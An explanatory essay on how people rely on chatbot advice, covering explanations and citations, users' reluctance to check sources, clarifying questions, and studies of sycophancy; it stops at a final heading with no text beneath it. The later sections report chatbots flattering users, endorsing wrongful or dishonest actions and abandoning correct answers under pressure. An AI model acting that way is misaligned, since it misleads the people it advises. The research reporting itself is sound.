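*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately and together. In the study, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw one prepared reply from a fictional chatbot. Half the replies were wrong. Some replies contained only the answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves.

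The last two columns below apply the earlier accuracy formula. With two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong one is right.

| What the reply added | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Accuracy when 50% of advice is correct | Accuracy when 90% of advice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
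| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more advice, both correct and wrong. Sources raised acceptance of correct advice by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 10, so they helped people tell the two apart. When a reply had both sources and an explanation, people accepted nearly as much wrong advice as when it had neither.

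Removing explanations on these grounds would still be a mistake. If people behaved the same way with a better chatbot, the combination would beat sources alone once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. But the explanation would help by persuading people to accept more of what the chatbot said, not by exposing errors. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, participants would do even better by accepting everything it said.

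The researchers chose unusual questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, which is probably why participants who saw only an answer accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found less favourable results for explanations among 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

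Explanations are poor at exposing errors because a language model can write a good explanation for a wrong answer. To produce explanations for wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why each one was correct, and the results resembled its ordinary replies. An explanation also may not show how the model reached its answer, though many of the 16 people in a smaller study by the same team believed it did, especially when the reply went step by step. Ruth can check the steps she sees, but if she has forgotten about tax, a sum that omits it will look complete to her.

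People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. In one reply, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions like this. People accepted 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations, so most people still missed or ignored the contradictions. The contradictions arose by accident, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. None of the correct answers had a contradictory explanation, so we don't know how much good advice people would reject if software highlighted every inconsistency.

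### Why people rarely open sources

Most of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants (189) never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports similarly low rates from a user study of several chatbots. ChatGPT's users checked references the most, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Users were still highly satisfied, even with a chatbot whose references were less accurate.

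Records of ordinary conversations show when users question a reply, though they don't include clicks. Biswas and Lin found that this questioning is concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users asked for support or disputed the answer at least 70% of the time. Of the conversations about technical problems, 14.0% fell in that tenth, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. One plausible reason is that a user finds out quickly when a suggested fix doesn't work. Someone who takes advice about a job may wait months to find out whether it was good, and may never know what the alternative would have been like.

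Users also questioned replies somewhat more often when the chatbot expressed uncertainty or invoked an authority. Such replies may simply contain more disputable claims, so this doesn't show that the wording made users suspicious. The earlier figure of 31.9% for replies that invoked an outside authority is probably too high, because a manual check suggests that about a third of the detected cases were false alarms. But even the corrected share, about 21%, is many times the share of replies with a web address, so users often had only the appeal to authority to judge by.

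Leaving a source unopened can be reasonable. Let *c* be the chance that the answer is right, *d* the chance that a check would correct an error, *L* the loss from acting on the error, and *k* the cost of checking. Checking pays if

(1 − *c*)·*d*·*L* > *k*

Suppose a mistake about the rent would cost Ruth £500, and reading the source would correct four out of five such mistakes. If she values her time at £20 an hour, a three-minute check costs her £1. The check is worth doing if the chance of a mistake is more than 0.25%, so she should almost certainly do it. It would never be worth doing if the mistake would cost her only £1.

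The participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment were closer to the second case. Everyone received $3.75 regardless of their answers, and people who opened a link spent about a minute longer on the question. We can infer little from the participants' behaviour about what someone would do with £500 at stake.

A long list of sources can look thorough but make checking less worthwhile. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, and found that the typical answer in English had 10 to 12 citations. If Ruth had to read twelve pages to find the one with the rent, the check would cost her £12 and be worthwhile only if the chance of an error were above 3%. She may believe the chance is below 3% even when it isn't.

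People who open sources seem to benefit. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Careful people are more likely to click, so the links don't account for the whole difference. Even among those who clicked, 63% gave the wrong answer.

### When the citation does not support the claim

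Kim and colleagues' sources were all real, relevant and mostly accurate, but ordinary users can't count on that. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which compared six chatbots on questions about the news, points to growing evidence that citations often fail to support the claims beside them. Frequent citation wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Six chatbots are too few, however, to rule out a relationship between how often a chatbot cites sources and how accurate it is.

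The effect of a bad citation depends on whether the user opens it. If she doesn't, it may still make the answer more convincing. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for having no links. If she does open it, she may notice the mismatch and become suspicious, as one person in the smaller study did when some links were dead or irrelevant. But she might also reject a correct answer because its link is bad. Bad citations lower *d* in the formula, so checking is worthwhile in fewer cases, just when the user most needs it.

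High stakes don't guarantee that people check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an American court penalised lawyers who had submitted fictitious precedents generated by an AI system. Lawyers are trained to look up precedents and have a professional duty to do so. Yet a database by Damien Charlotin, which Blanchard and colleagues cite, listed 1,434 cases involving AI hallucinations worldwide by May 2026. The total doesn't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many used AI and caught the errors.

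A better design would make claims quicker to check and mismatches easier to see. Warren and colleagues showed their interviewees mock-ups in which clicking a citation opened a panel inside the chat with excerpts from the cited page. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a working version for data analysis. Users hover over a claim about website visits to see the steps and results behind it, and the software can highlight inconsistencies between the claim and that analysis. In two online experiments, these citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate than they did without an explanation. With the highlighting, the citations also made wrong claims seem less accurate.

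Those were judgements about claims, not decisions, and the researchers call for tests of whether people choose better. A chatbot that used this design for Ruth's rent could show the figure beside the relevant line of the letting agent's page. If the line gave the price of a room rather than a whole flat, she could see the problem without opening twelve links. But she would still have to read the line, and a citation for the rent would not help her remember the tax.

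## What should a chatbot do when it lacks information it needs?

Suppose Ruth's chatbot gets the tax right and links every figure to a page that supports it. Its advice could still be bad, because it doesn't know that her mother is ill and lives ten minutes away. Checking the figures won't reveal the problem, since every one of them is correct. The chatbot could do one of four things:

- It could *assume silently* that Ruth has no ties to Leeds and recommend Bristol.
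- It could *ask a clarifying question*, such as "Does anyone in Leeds depend on you?", before it advises.
- It could *give conditional advice* that names the missing fact: "If nobody in Leeds depends on you, the move looks worthwhile. If someone does, work out who would look after them before you decide."
- It could *decline to advise* and suggest that she talk to someone who knows her situation.

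Silent assumptions are hard to spot. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one meaning, from underspecified ones, which are clear but leave out a fact needed for the answer. A reader can find an ambiguity in the wording, but an underspecified request looks complete. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine. "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" is a clear question, but the answer may be different if the person asking is pregnant.

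### What a question is worth

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to buy or rent a flat. In this invented example, buying is worth 100 points to her if she stays for five years and −60 if she leaves sooner, because of the costs of buying and selling. Renting is worth 20 points either way. The chance that she stays is 0.6.

If the chatbot doesn't ask about her plans, the expected value of buying is

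0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−60) = 36

This is more than the 20 points from renting, so the chatbot should recommend buying. If it asks first and she knows the answer, it can recommend buying if she will stay and renting if she won't. The expected value is then

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

The question is therefore worth 68 − 36 = 32 points. This difference, the *value of information*, is what someone can expect if she decides with the answer, minus the best she can expect without it.

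The whole gain comes from the people who will leave. They would have bought and lost 60 points, but now they rent and gain 20. Each of them is 80 points better off, so the average gain per person is 0.4 × 80 = 32 points. The people who will stay get the same advice as before.

A question is useful for a decision only if its answer could change the choice. If buying were worth 100 points to people who stay and 30 to people who leave, it would be better than renting in both cases. Asking whether the user will stay would help predict how well her purchase would turn out, but she should buy either way.

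A question is also worth little if the chatbot's best guess is nearly always right. If the chance of staying were 0.95, the question would be worth only 0.05 × 80 = 4 points, so the chatbot shouldn't ask it if answering took 5 points' worth of effort. A chatbot should therefore start with the question whose answer is most likely to make an important difference to the choice, even if it is less sure about other facts.

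People don't always know the answer, especially when it concerns the future. Suppose 80% of the people who will stay and 80% of those who will leave correctly predict what they will do. The expected value of asking is then 52 points, so the question adds 16 points, half as much as before.

Giving conditional advice can work as well as asking a question. If the chatbot says "Buy if you will stay for five years, otherwise rent", and everyone knows which case applies to them and acts on it, the expected value is again 68. If a quarter of people ignore the condition and buy anyway, the expected value falls to 60.

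The value of declining to advise depends on what the user does instead. If she tosses a coin, her expected value is 28, which is worse than if the chatbot had silently assumed she would stay. If she consults a human adviser who asks the right question and charges the equivalent of 10 points, her expected value is 58.

| What the chatbot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Assumes she will stay and recommends buying | 36 |
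| Asks, and she knows the answer | 68 |
| Asks, and 80% of answers are right | 52 |
| Gives conditional advice that everyone applies | 68 |
| Gives conditional advice that a quarter ignore | 60 |
| Declines, and she tosses a coin | 28 |
| Declines, and she pays an adviser | 58 |

Conditional advice doesn't require users to reveal anything, which matters to people who are uncomfortable sharing health information with a chatbot. Users who don't know the missing fact also learn what to find out. But conditional advice quickly becomes unwieldy, because three missing yes-or-no facts produce eight possible situations, and the chatbot might have to cover them all. If it asks for the facts instead, it only has to advise on the situation that applies.

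Declining to answer makes most sense when the user can't supply the missing fact and a mistake could be serious. If a user asks whether a painkiller is safe with her other medicine but can't remember its name, the chatbot should send her to a pharmacist. In an emergency, the chatbot should give urgent advice before asking questions. A man with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance whatever his diet or family history, so asking about them first would only delay him.

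### Whether models notice the gap

To get the full 32 points from a question, a chatbot has to notice that the fact is missing, ask about it, get a correct answer and use it well. Most models in recent tests answered without asking.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial chatbot and made two incomplete versions of each. One left out what the user wanted done but kept the details, and the other also left out some of the details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". The researchers then recorded whether each model's first reply was a question or an answer.

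| Model | Asked when the goal was missing | Asked when the goal and details were missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

These rates may make the models look worse than they are. The researchers sorted first replies into questions and answers, so a reply that stated its assumptions or gave conditional advice would presumably have counted as an answer. Users can also correct a chatbot that gives the wrong kind of help with an article, though they may not realise when advice about a job is wrong because information was missing.

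*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found a higher rate. Five models asked for clarification 33.7% of the time when researchers removed the words that identified what a question was about. This missing information may have been easier to notice. In 469 cases, a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question. It got only the complete version right in 97 of these cases and only the incomplete version right in 20, so removing the words lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

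An answer to an incomplete question can be accurate and still be of little use. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents, which search for sources and write a report. Leaving a single key detail out of the question often made the reports cover less of what the user needed, but there was no sign that the agents made up more of their cited claims. Someone who followed the links would have found sources that supported the report, even though it answered a slightly different question.

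The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ask for missing information. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, it asked questions in response to 38.4% of the requests with a missing goal and 47.2% of those with missing details too. But it also asked questions in response to 42.8% of the complete requests, so the instruction made it ask more often without making it much better at recognising when it needed to.

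Training worked much better. The researchers generated possible questions for each stage of a conversation and rewarded the model for those that uncovered missing information and led to better final answers. The trained model asked questions in response to 88.4% of one kind of incomplete request and 91.2% of the other, but only 5.2% of complete requests. Its answers also matched users' hidden requirements better, and the score for this on the vaguest requests rose from 0.38 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

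However, the "user" in these conversations was a program that revealed a fact whenever the model asked a matching question. Real people misunderstand questions, give half an answer or change the subject. The skill also transferred only partly to another test of ambiguous factual questions, where the trained model asked a question 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%.

Better questions could have recovered only some of the accuracy lost in the Oxford medical trial, because most of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. Zhang and colleagues, however, blame incomplete descriptions for the whole loss.

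Models that ask for missing information may still do it badly. *LHAW* (2026), which tested AI agents on long tasks with simulated users, had another model grade the agents' questions. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. In trials where the agent asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions 38% of the time, and Google's Gemini models asked too little 31% of the time.

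### Whether models use the answer

Asking for missing information helps only if the chatbot uses the reply well. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a detector to flag when a model had too little information and should ask for more. The detector was much more precise than chance, and models using it did almost as well as models that were told when something was missing. Yet across four models, using the detector didn't reliably produce better results than letting the model answer as usual. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to how the models used the clarification.

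A study of financial advice had similar results. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write messages to a chatbot describing their finances, then asking how much to spend and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, gives a typical example, in which someone asks where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards but doesn't mention their age, their debts or when they will need the money.

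The researchers then simulated the lives of 1,000 people from the age of 22. For each simulated year, they took prompts written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, replaced any figures in them with the simulated person's, and sent them to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest, and the simulated person followed it exactly. Chance then determined what happened to their job, pay and investments. To compare groups of writers, the researchers reran the simulation with each group's prompts while keeping the chance events the same.

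| Whose prompts led to less wealth | Average shortfall at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong, compared with people who got them all right | $46,000 (4.1%) | Less money in shares |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with people who had | $100,000 (5.7%) | Lower saving |
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) | Less money in shares |

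Less wealth at 60 doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. Shares earn more on average but are riskier, and people who save less have more to spend while they are young. GPT-5.2 also recommended more saving than standard economic theory can easily justify. Its advice would suit someone who cares slightly more about next year's spending than this year's, so the lower saving recommended to people without AI experience is not clearly a mistake.

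Clarifying questions may do little to change a chatbot's financial advice overall. When Choukhmane and colleagues added facts such as age, income, savings and existing investments to people's prompts, the recommended spending and share of money in stocks barely changed. The main improvement was that the advice relied less on rules of thumb. For example, 18.7% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, down from 31.0%. This check looked at the advice as a whole, so missing facts could still explain part of the differences between groups. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) links the shortfall for less financially literate people to missing information, because their prompts revealed less about their situation and the advice was less personal.

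A prompt written by the researchers had more effect. Besides the facts, it gave assumptions about taxes, pensions and investment returns, and told the model to act as a professional trained in planning finances over a lifetime. The model then recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss for people who had savings to draw on. It still rarely advised people to *rebalance*, or restore their intended mix of investments after prices have moved. Most users couldn't write such a prompt, and a chatbot couldn't get its contents by asking them about their finances, but a developer could include those instructions for everyone.

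The study also found that the model made an assumption without telling the user. The researchers took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. With the female label, the model recommended putting 0.54 percentage points less into diversified share funds that year. Differences in what men and women wrote accounted for another 0.96 points. The model may have used gender as a rough guide to how much risk someone would accept. Choukhmane and colleagues say that models should ideally make this kind of inference explicit. Asking users how much risk they would accept would be better still, because many women are willing to take more risk than the average man.

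These are the effects of following the advice exactly, year after year. The study didn't test whether people would do that. The broad patterns were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

### What questions do to the user

When a chatbot asks for missing information, its questions should be easy to notice. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google health chatbot that asks about the user's situation. When it put its questions in long replies, only one of ten people answered them directly. Others overlooked them or thought they were rhetorical. The final version therefore showed its questions in the conversation and its current best answer in a separate column.

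In a later study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with this chatbot and with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The questioning chatbot asked for clarification in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary version. People found it more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which one to use next time. Their conversations with it about symptoms were also longer, averaging 4.96 turns compared with 3.29. The researchers told participants not to act on either chatbot's answers and did not measure their decisions.

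In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's questions affect how carefully people examine its advice. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each task had three parts, each with one fixed requirement and one matter of taste. The chatbot asked half the participants about their preferences on two of the three parts before presenting a plan, and gave the other half a plan straight away.

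The researchers had prepared the plans in advance. Each participant saw one plan that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The chatbot asked whether the participant wanted to install it herself, and a faulty plan matched her preference but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so she could find the fault by checking the plan against them.

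| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time deciding on changes | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Confidence in using the plan unchanged (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Pointed out the fault in a faulty plan | 38% | 30% |

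The questions made people more likely to accept plans of both kinds. They also made people spend less time on plans without any fault, so the time saved wasn't only because they reported fewer errors. The difference in the last row could be due to chance. People who had answered questions opened sources for 37% of plans, compared with 46% for those who hadn't, but this difference could also be due to chance.

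Participants accepted more plans partly because the plans were better. After the questions, two parts of each plan matched the participant's preferences. Without the questions, the researchers chose all the preferences at random. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of plans to 11%. Rejecting a correct plan out of dislike isn't a mistake, so the rise from 61% to 76% does not show that people became better at judging plans.

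The rise in acceptance of faulty plans is more worrying. Most of it came from plans with faults in the parts the chatbot had asked about. People accepted 60% of those plans, compared with 43% when the fault was in a part it hadn't asked about and 39% when it had asked no questions. They also pointed out the fault less often when the chatbot had asked about that part (23% compared with 37%).

Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may feel that a matter is settled once they have discussed it with a chatbot. They may also check a plan less carefully when it reflects what they have just said. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the chatbot always used the participants' answers. Participants who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but their ratings of trust didn't change measurably.

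Such questions do more good than harm only if the chatbot is right often enough. Suppose accepting a correct plan counts as a success, and anyone who rejects a faulty plan then finds a good one. The questions raised acceptance by 15 percentage points for correct plans and 13 for faulty ones, so they would help if more than about 46% of plans were correct. Only a third were correct in the experiment, so the questions would have lowered the success rate by about 4 points. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time, they would have raised it by about 12 points. At that accuracy, they would do more harm than good only if accepting a faulty plan were at least ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

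That estimate counts every rejection of a correct plan as a failure, so it makes the questions look somewhat better than they were. But it also leaves out their main purpose, which is to make the advice right more often, because the researchers fixed the share of faulty plans and the questions were about tastes rather than facts that determined the right choice. If Ruth's chatbot asks about her mother, it may avoid a serious mistake that checking would not have revealed. She should still check the rent afterwards, even if the chatbot now seems to understand her.

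The experiment has other limits. Participants did not have to use the lock or take the trip, and the bonus for careful answers was only 20p. Both increases in acceptance were statistically significant, but differences that large would occur by chance about 3% to 4% of the time if there were no real effect. The direction of the effect on faulty plans is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### Whether naming the gap works better

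Conditional advice might avoid this loss of caution, because the user has to compare the condition with her own situation before acting. But she might skip the condition, as people skipped the questions in long replies from Google's chatbot. None of these studies shows which is more likely, because none measures what people decide after a chatbot discloses what information it lacks.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* comes closest to answering this question. It distinguishes cases where research agents asked for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or failed to notice that information was missing. But it scores the agents' reports and doesn't study users making decisions. Zheng and colleagues propose showing people which requirements the chatbot has checked and which conclusions depend on assumptions, but they haven't tested this. They also warn that marking a topic as "covered"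 could make people check it even less.

Like a warning, a disclosure would probably have to be specific to be of much use to Ruth, for example "I've assumed that nobody in Leeds depends on you." The chatbot could write that only if it realised that Ruth might have someone to look after, and it would need to realise the same thing to ask her about it.

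## Does an agreeable chatbot lead people to worse choices?

Suppose the chatbot does ask about Ruth's mother and Ruth answers honestly. It now has the facts it needs, but Ruth still sounds keen on Bristol. The chatbot could point out that the move will be hard on her mother. Or it could say that Ruth deserves a fresh start and that her mother would want her to be happy, which is pleasant to read but isn't based on anything she typed.

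Many researchers expect this kind of sycophancy to lead people to worse decisions. Two large experiments published in 2026 seem to have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

### Telling sycophancy from fair agreement

If Ruth correctly calculates that she would be £240 worse off, the chatbot should agree with her. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophancy only when the chatbot validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should correct, qualify or resist. To apply this definition, an evaluator has to know whether the user is right, but often nobody knows who is right in a quarrel.

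A chatbot can also be sycophantic while contradicting the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you". Cheng and colleagues call this *social sycophancy*, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image.

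There are several metrics for sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini under different standing instructions.

| Instruction to the model | Agreed with the user's stated opinion | Accepted the user's assumptions | Told both sides of a conflict they weren't in the wrong | Right answer after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 20.3% | 19.4% | 81.9% |
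| None | 71.7% | 50.5% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 71.6% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

(In the first column, 50% would be neutral.)

The instructions barely affected the model's knowledge. On exam questions that included no opinion from the user, every version got 53% or 54% right.

Another version was told to be supportive but could still criticise gently. It validated users in 94% of replies, as often as the most agreeable version, but in just 41% of conflicts it told both sides that they weren't in the wrong. Measuring only validation would have shown no difference between the two versions.

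Counting how often a model changes its answer under pressure can also be misleading. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this rate doesn't separate how strongly the user's claim influences the model from how strongly the model favored its original answer.

Companies use automated classifiers to check real conversations. Anthropic used one to check whether Claude would push back, keep its position when challenged, praise ideas in proportion to their merit and speak frankly, according to a description that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. The classifier flagged 38% of conversations about spirituality and, as mentioned earlier, 25% of those about relationships.

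### How approval turns into agreement

To collect training data, developers often show people two replies and ask which is better. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described the replies in one of Anthropic's datasets by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected a reply's chance of being chosen. Replies that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen, other things being equal.

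The preference for agreeable replies is weak, though. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded a sample of comparisons from Anthropic's data, the winning reply was more agreeable than the losing one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and only 1.5 points in a third dataset. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid and agreement was appropriate.

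Even a weak preference can produce a strong tendency. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. A model that imitated them would give that reply 55% of the time. But training rewards whichever reply people are more likely to choose, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In the standard form of this method, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by

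(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave the agreeable reply half the time and β is 0.1, it will give it 88% of the time after training. With a β of 0.05, it will do so 98% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification formally and proposes a change to training that prevents it. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on such preferences.)

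In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it three days later.

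Sycophancy can also arise without human ratings. Developers sometimes have a second model grade replies for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the grading instructions played those qualities down. The researchers had picked the qualities most likely to have this effect. Inserting a profile of the user just before her message had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models.

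### Advice about a quarrel

In a *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues first compared people with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They used an automated judge to classify whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

On 3,027 requests for personal advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models did so 48% more (49% in its summary), which appears to mean percentage points, since the figures are differences from the human rate. That would put the models at about 87%. The models also endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all selected because the forum had judged that the writer was in the wrong. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models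 endorsed the action 47% of the time.

These rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the replies to 3,027 requests for advice counted, so the 87% endorsement rate is a share of the clear replies, not of everyone who asked.

The researchers then tested how endorsement affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 American participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum, as the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

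| Difference between endorsing and disapproving replies | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second imagined-dispute experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In the real-conflict experiment, the interval for willingness to make amends runs from −0.75 to −0.22, so even the smallest of these effects is unlikely to be chance. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies from the chatbot, compared with 50% after endorsing ones.

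Making the replies warmer or more neutral in tone did not change these effects, and neither did telling participants that a human had written them. The content may matter more, because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Yet participants often described the endorsing chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some standard for judging people's decisions, and by that standard those who read an endorsing reply accepted wrong advice. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault. Someone whose brother had cheated her would be right to feel wronged and might be right not to apologise. The third experiment therefore shows that the chatbots influenced people, but not that endorsement led them to worse decisions. It also measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

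### Thirty other decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured actual choices and included a condition without a chatbot. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each completed ten of 30 tasks common in economics experiments, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing in a fund or estimating a tax bill. Most tasks involved real money, usually a few dollars.

After reading each task, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger little or a lot. Chance then decided what happened next:

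- In the *control* condition, they went straight to the decision.
- In the *ordinary* condition, they first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.
- In the *more sycophantic* condition, the same chatbot had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction increased that share to 77%.

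Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap in average choices between people who leaned opposite ways on a task, which they call *polarisation*. In the control condition the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot it was 0.22 smaller, because both groups moved away from their leanings by about the same amount. With the more sycophantic chatbot it was only 0.03 smaller than in the control condition, which could easily be chance. The extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the ordinary chatbot's effect but did not make choices more polarised than in the control condition.

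Few researchers expected this. Of 249 that Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would increase polarisation.

Part of the effect may be noise. In the three tasks with only two options, if nearly everyone ends up choosing the option they lean towards, careless switching can only bring the groups closer together. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices in those tasks, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations, which was still clearly different from zero.

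Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot reduces polarisation because it tells people things they had overlooked, even while it agrees with them. One participant was leaning towards taking many paid counting jobs. The chatbot told him that more jobs could increase his earnings, but warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than people expect.

The accuracy results support this explanation. On the seven tasks with objectively correct answers, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot than without one. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by less, though that difference wasn't always statistically significant.

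### Why closer choices aren't always better

Lower polarisation means only that two groups have moved closer together. Suppose people have £100 each to invest. Those who lean towards shares put £70 into them, and those who lean against put in £30. After talking to a chatbot, they put in £66 and £34, so the gap has shrunk by a fifth, about as much as in the experiment. Whether they now invest better depends on how much they should put into shares.

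| Best amount to put in shares | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| £50 for everyone | £20 | £16 |
| £80 for everyone | £30 | £30 |
| £70 for those leaning towards shares, £30 for the others | £0 | £4 |

In the last case, people's leanings reflected how much risk suited them, and the chatbot talked them out of good decisions. A chatbot that gave everyone the same bad advice would also reduce polarisation.

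The accuracy result is therefore better evidence that the chatbot helped, but it covers only seven of the 30 tasks. For most of the others, Conlon and Schwardmann rely on people's confidence that they had chosen well, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks without an objective answer. Confidence is a poor guide here, as it was for the law-school questions described earlier, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised confidence more than the ordinary one did but reduced errors less.

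### How both findings can be true

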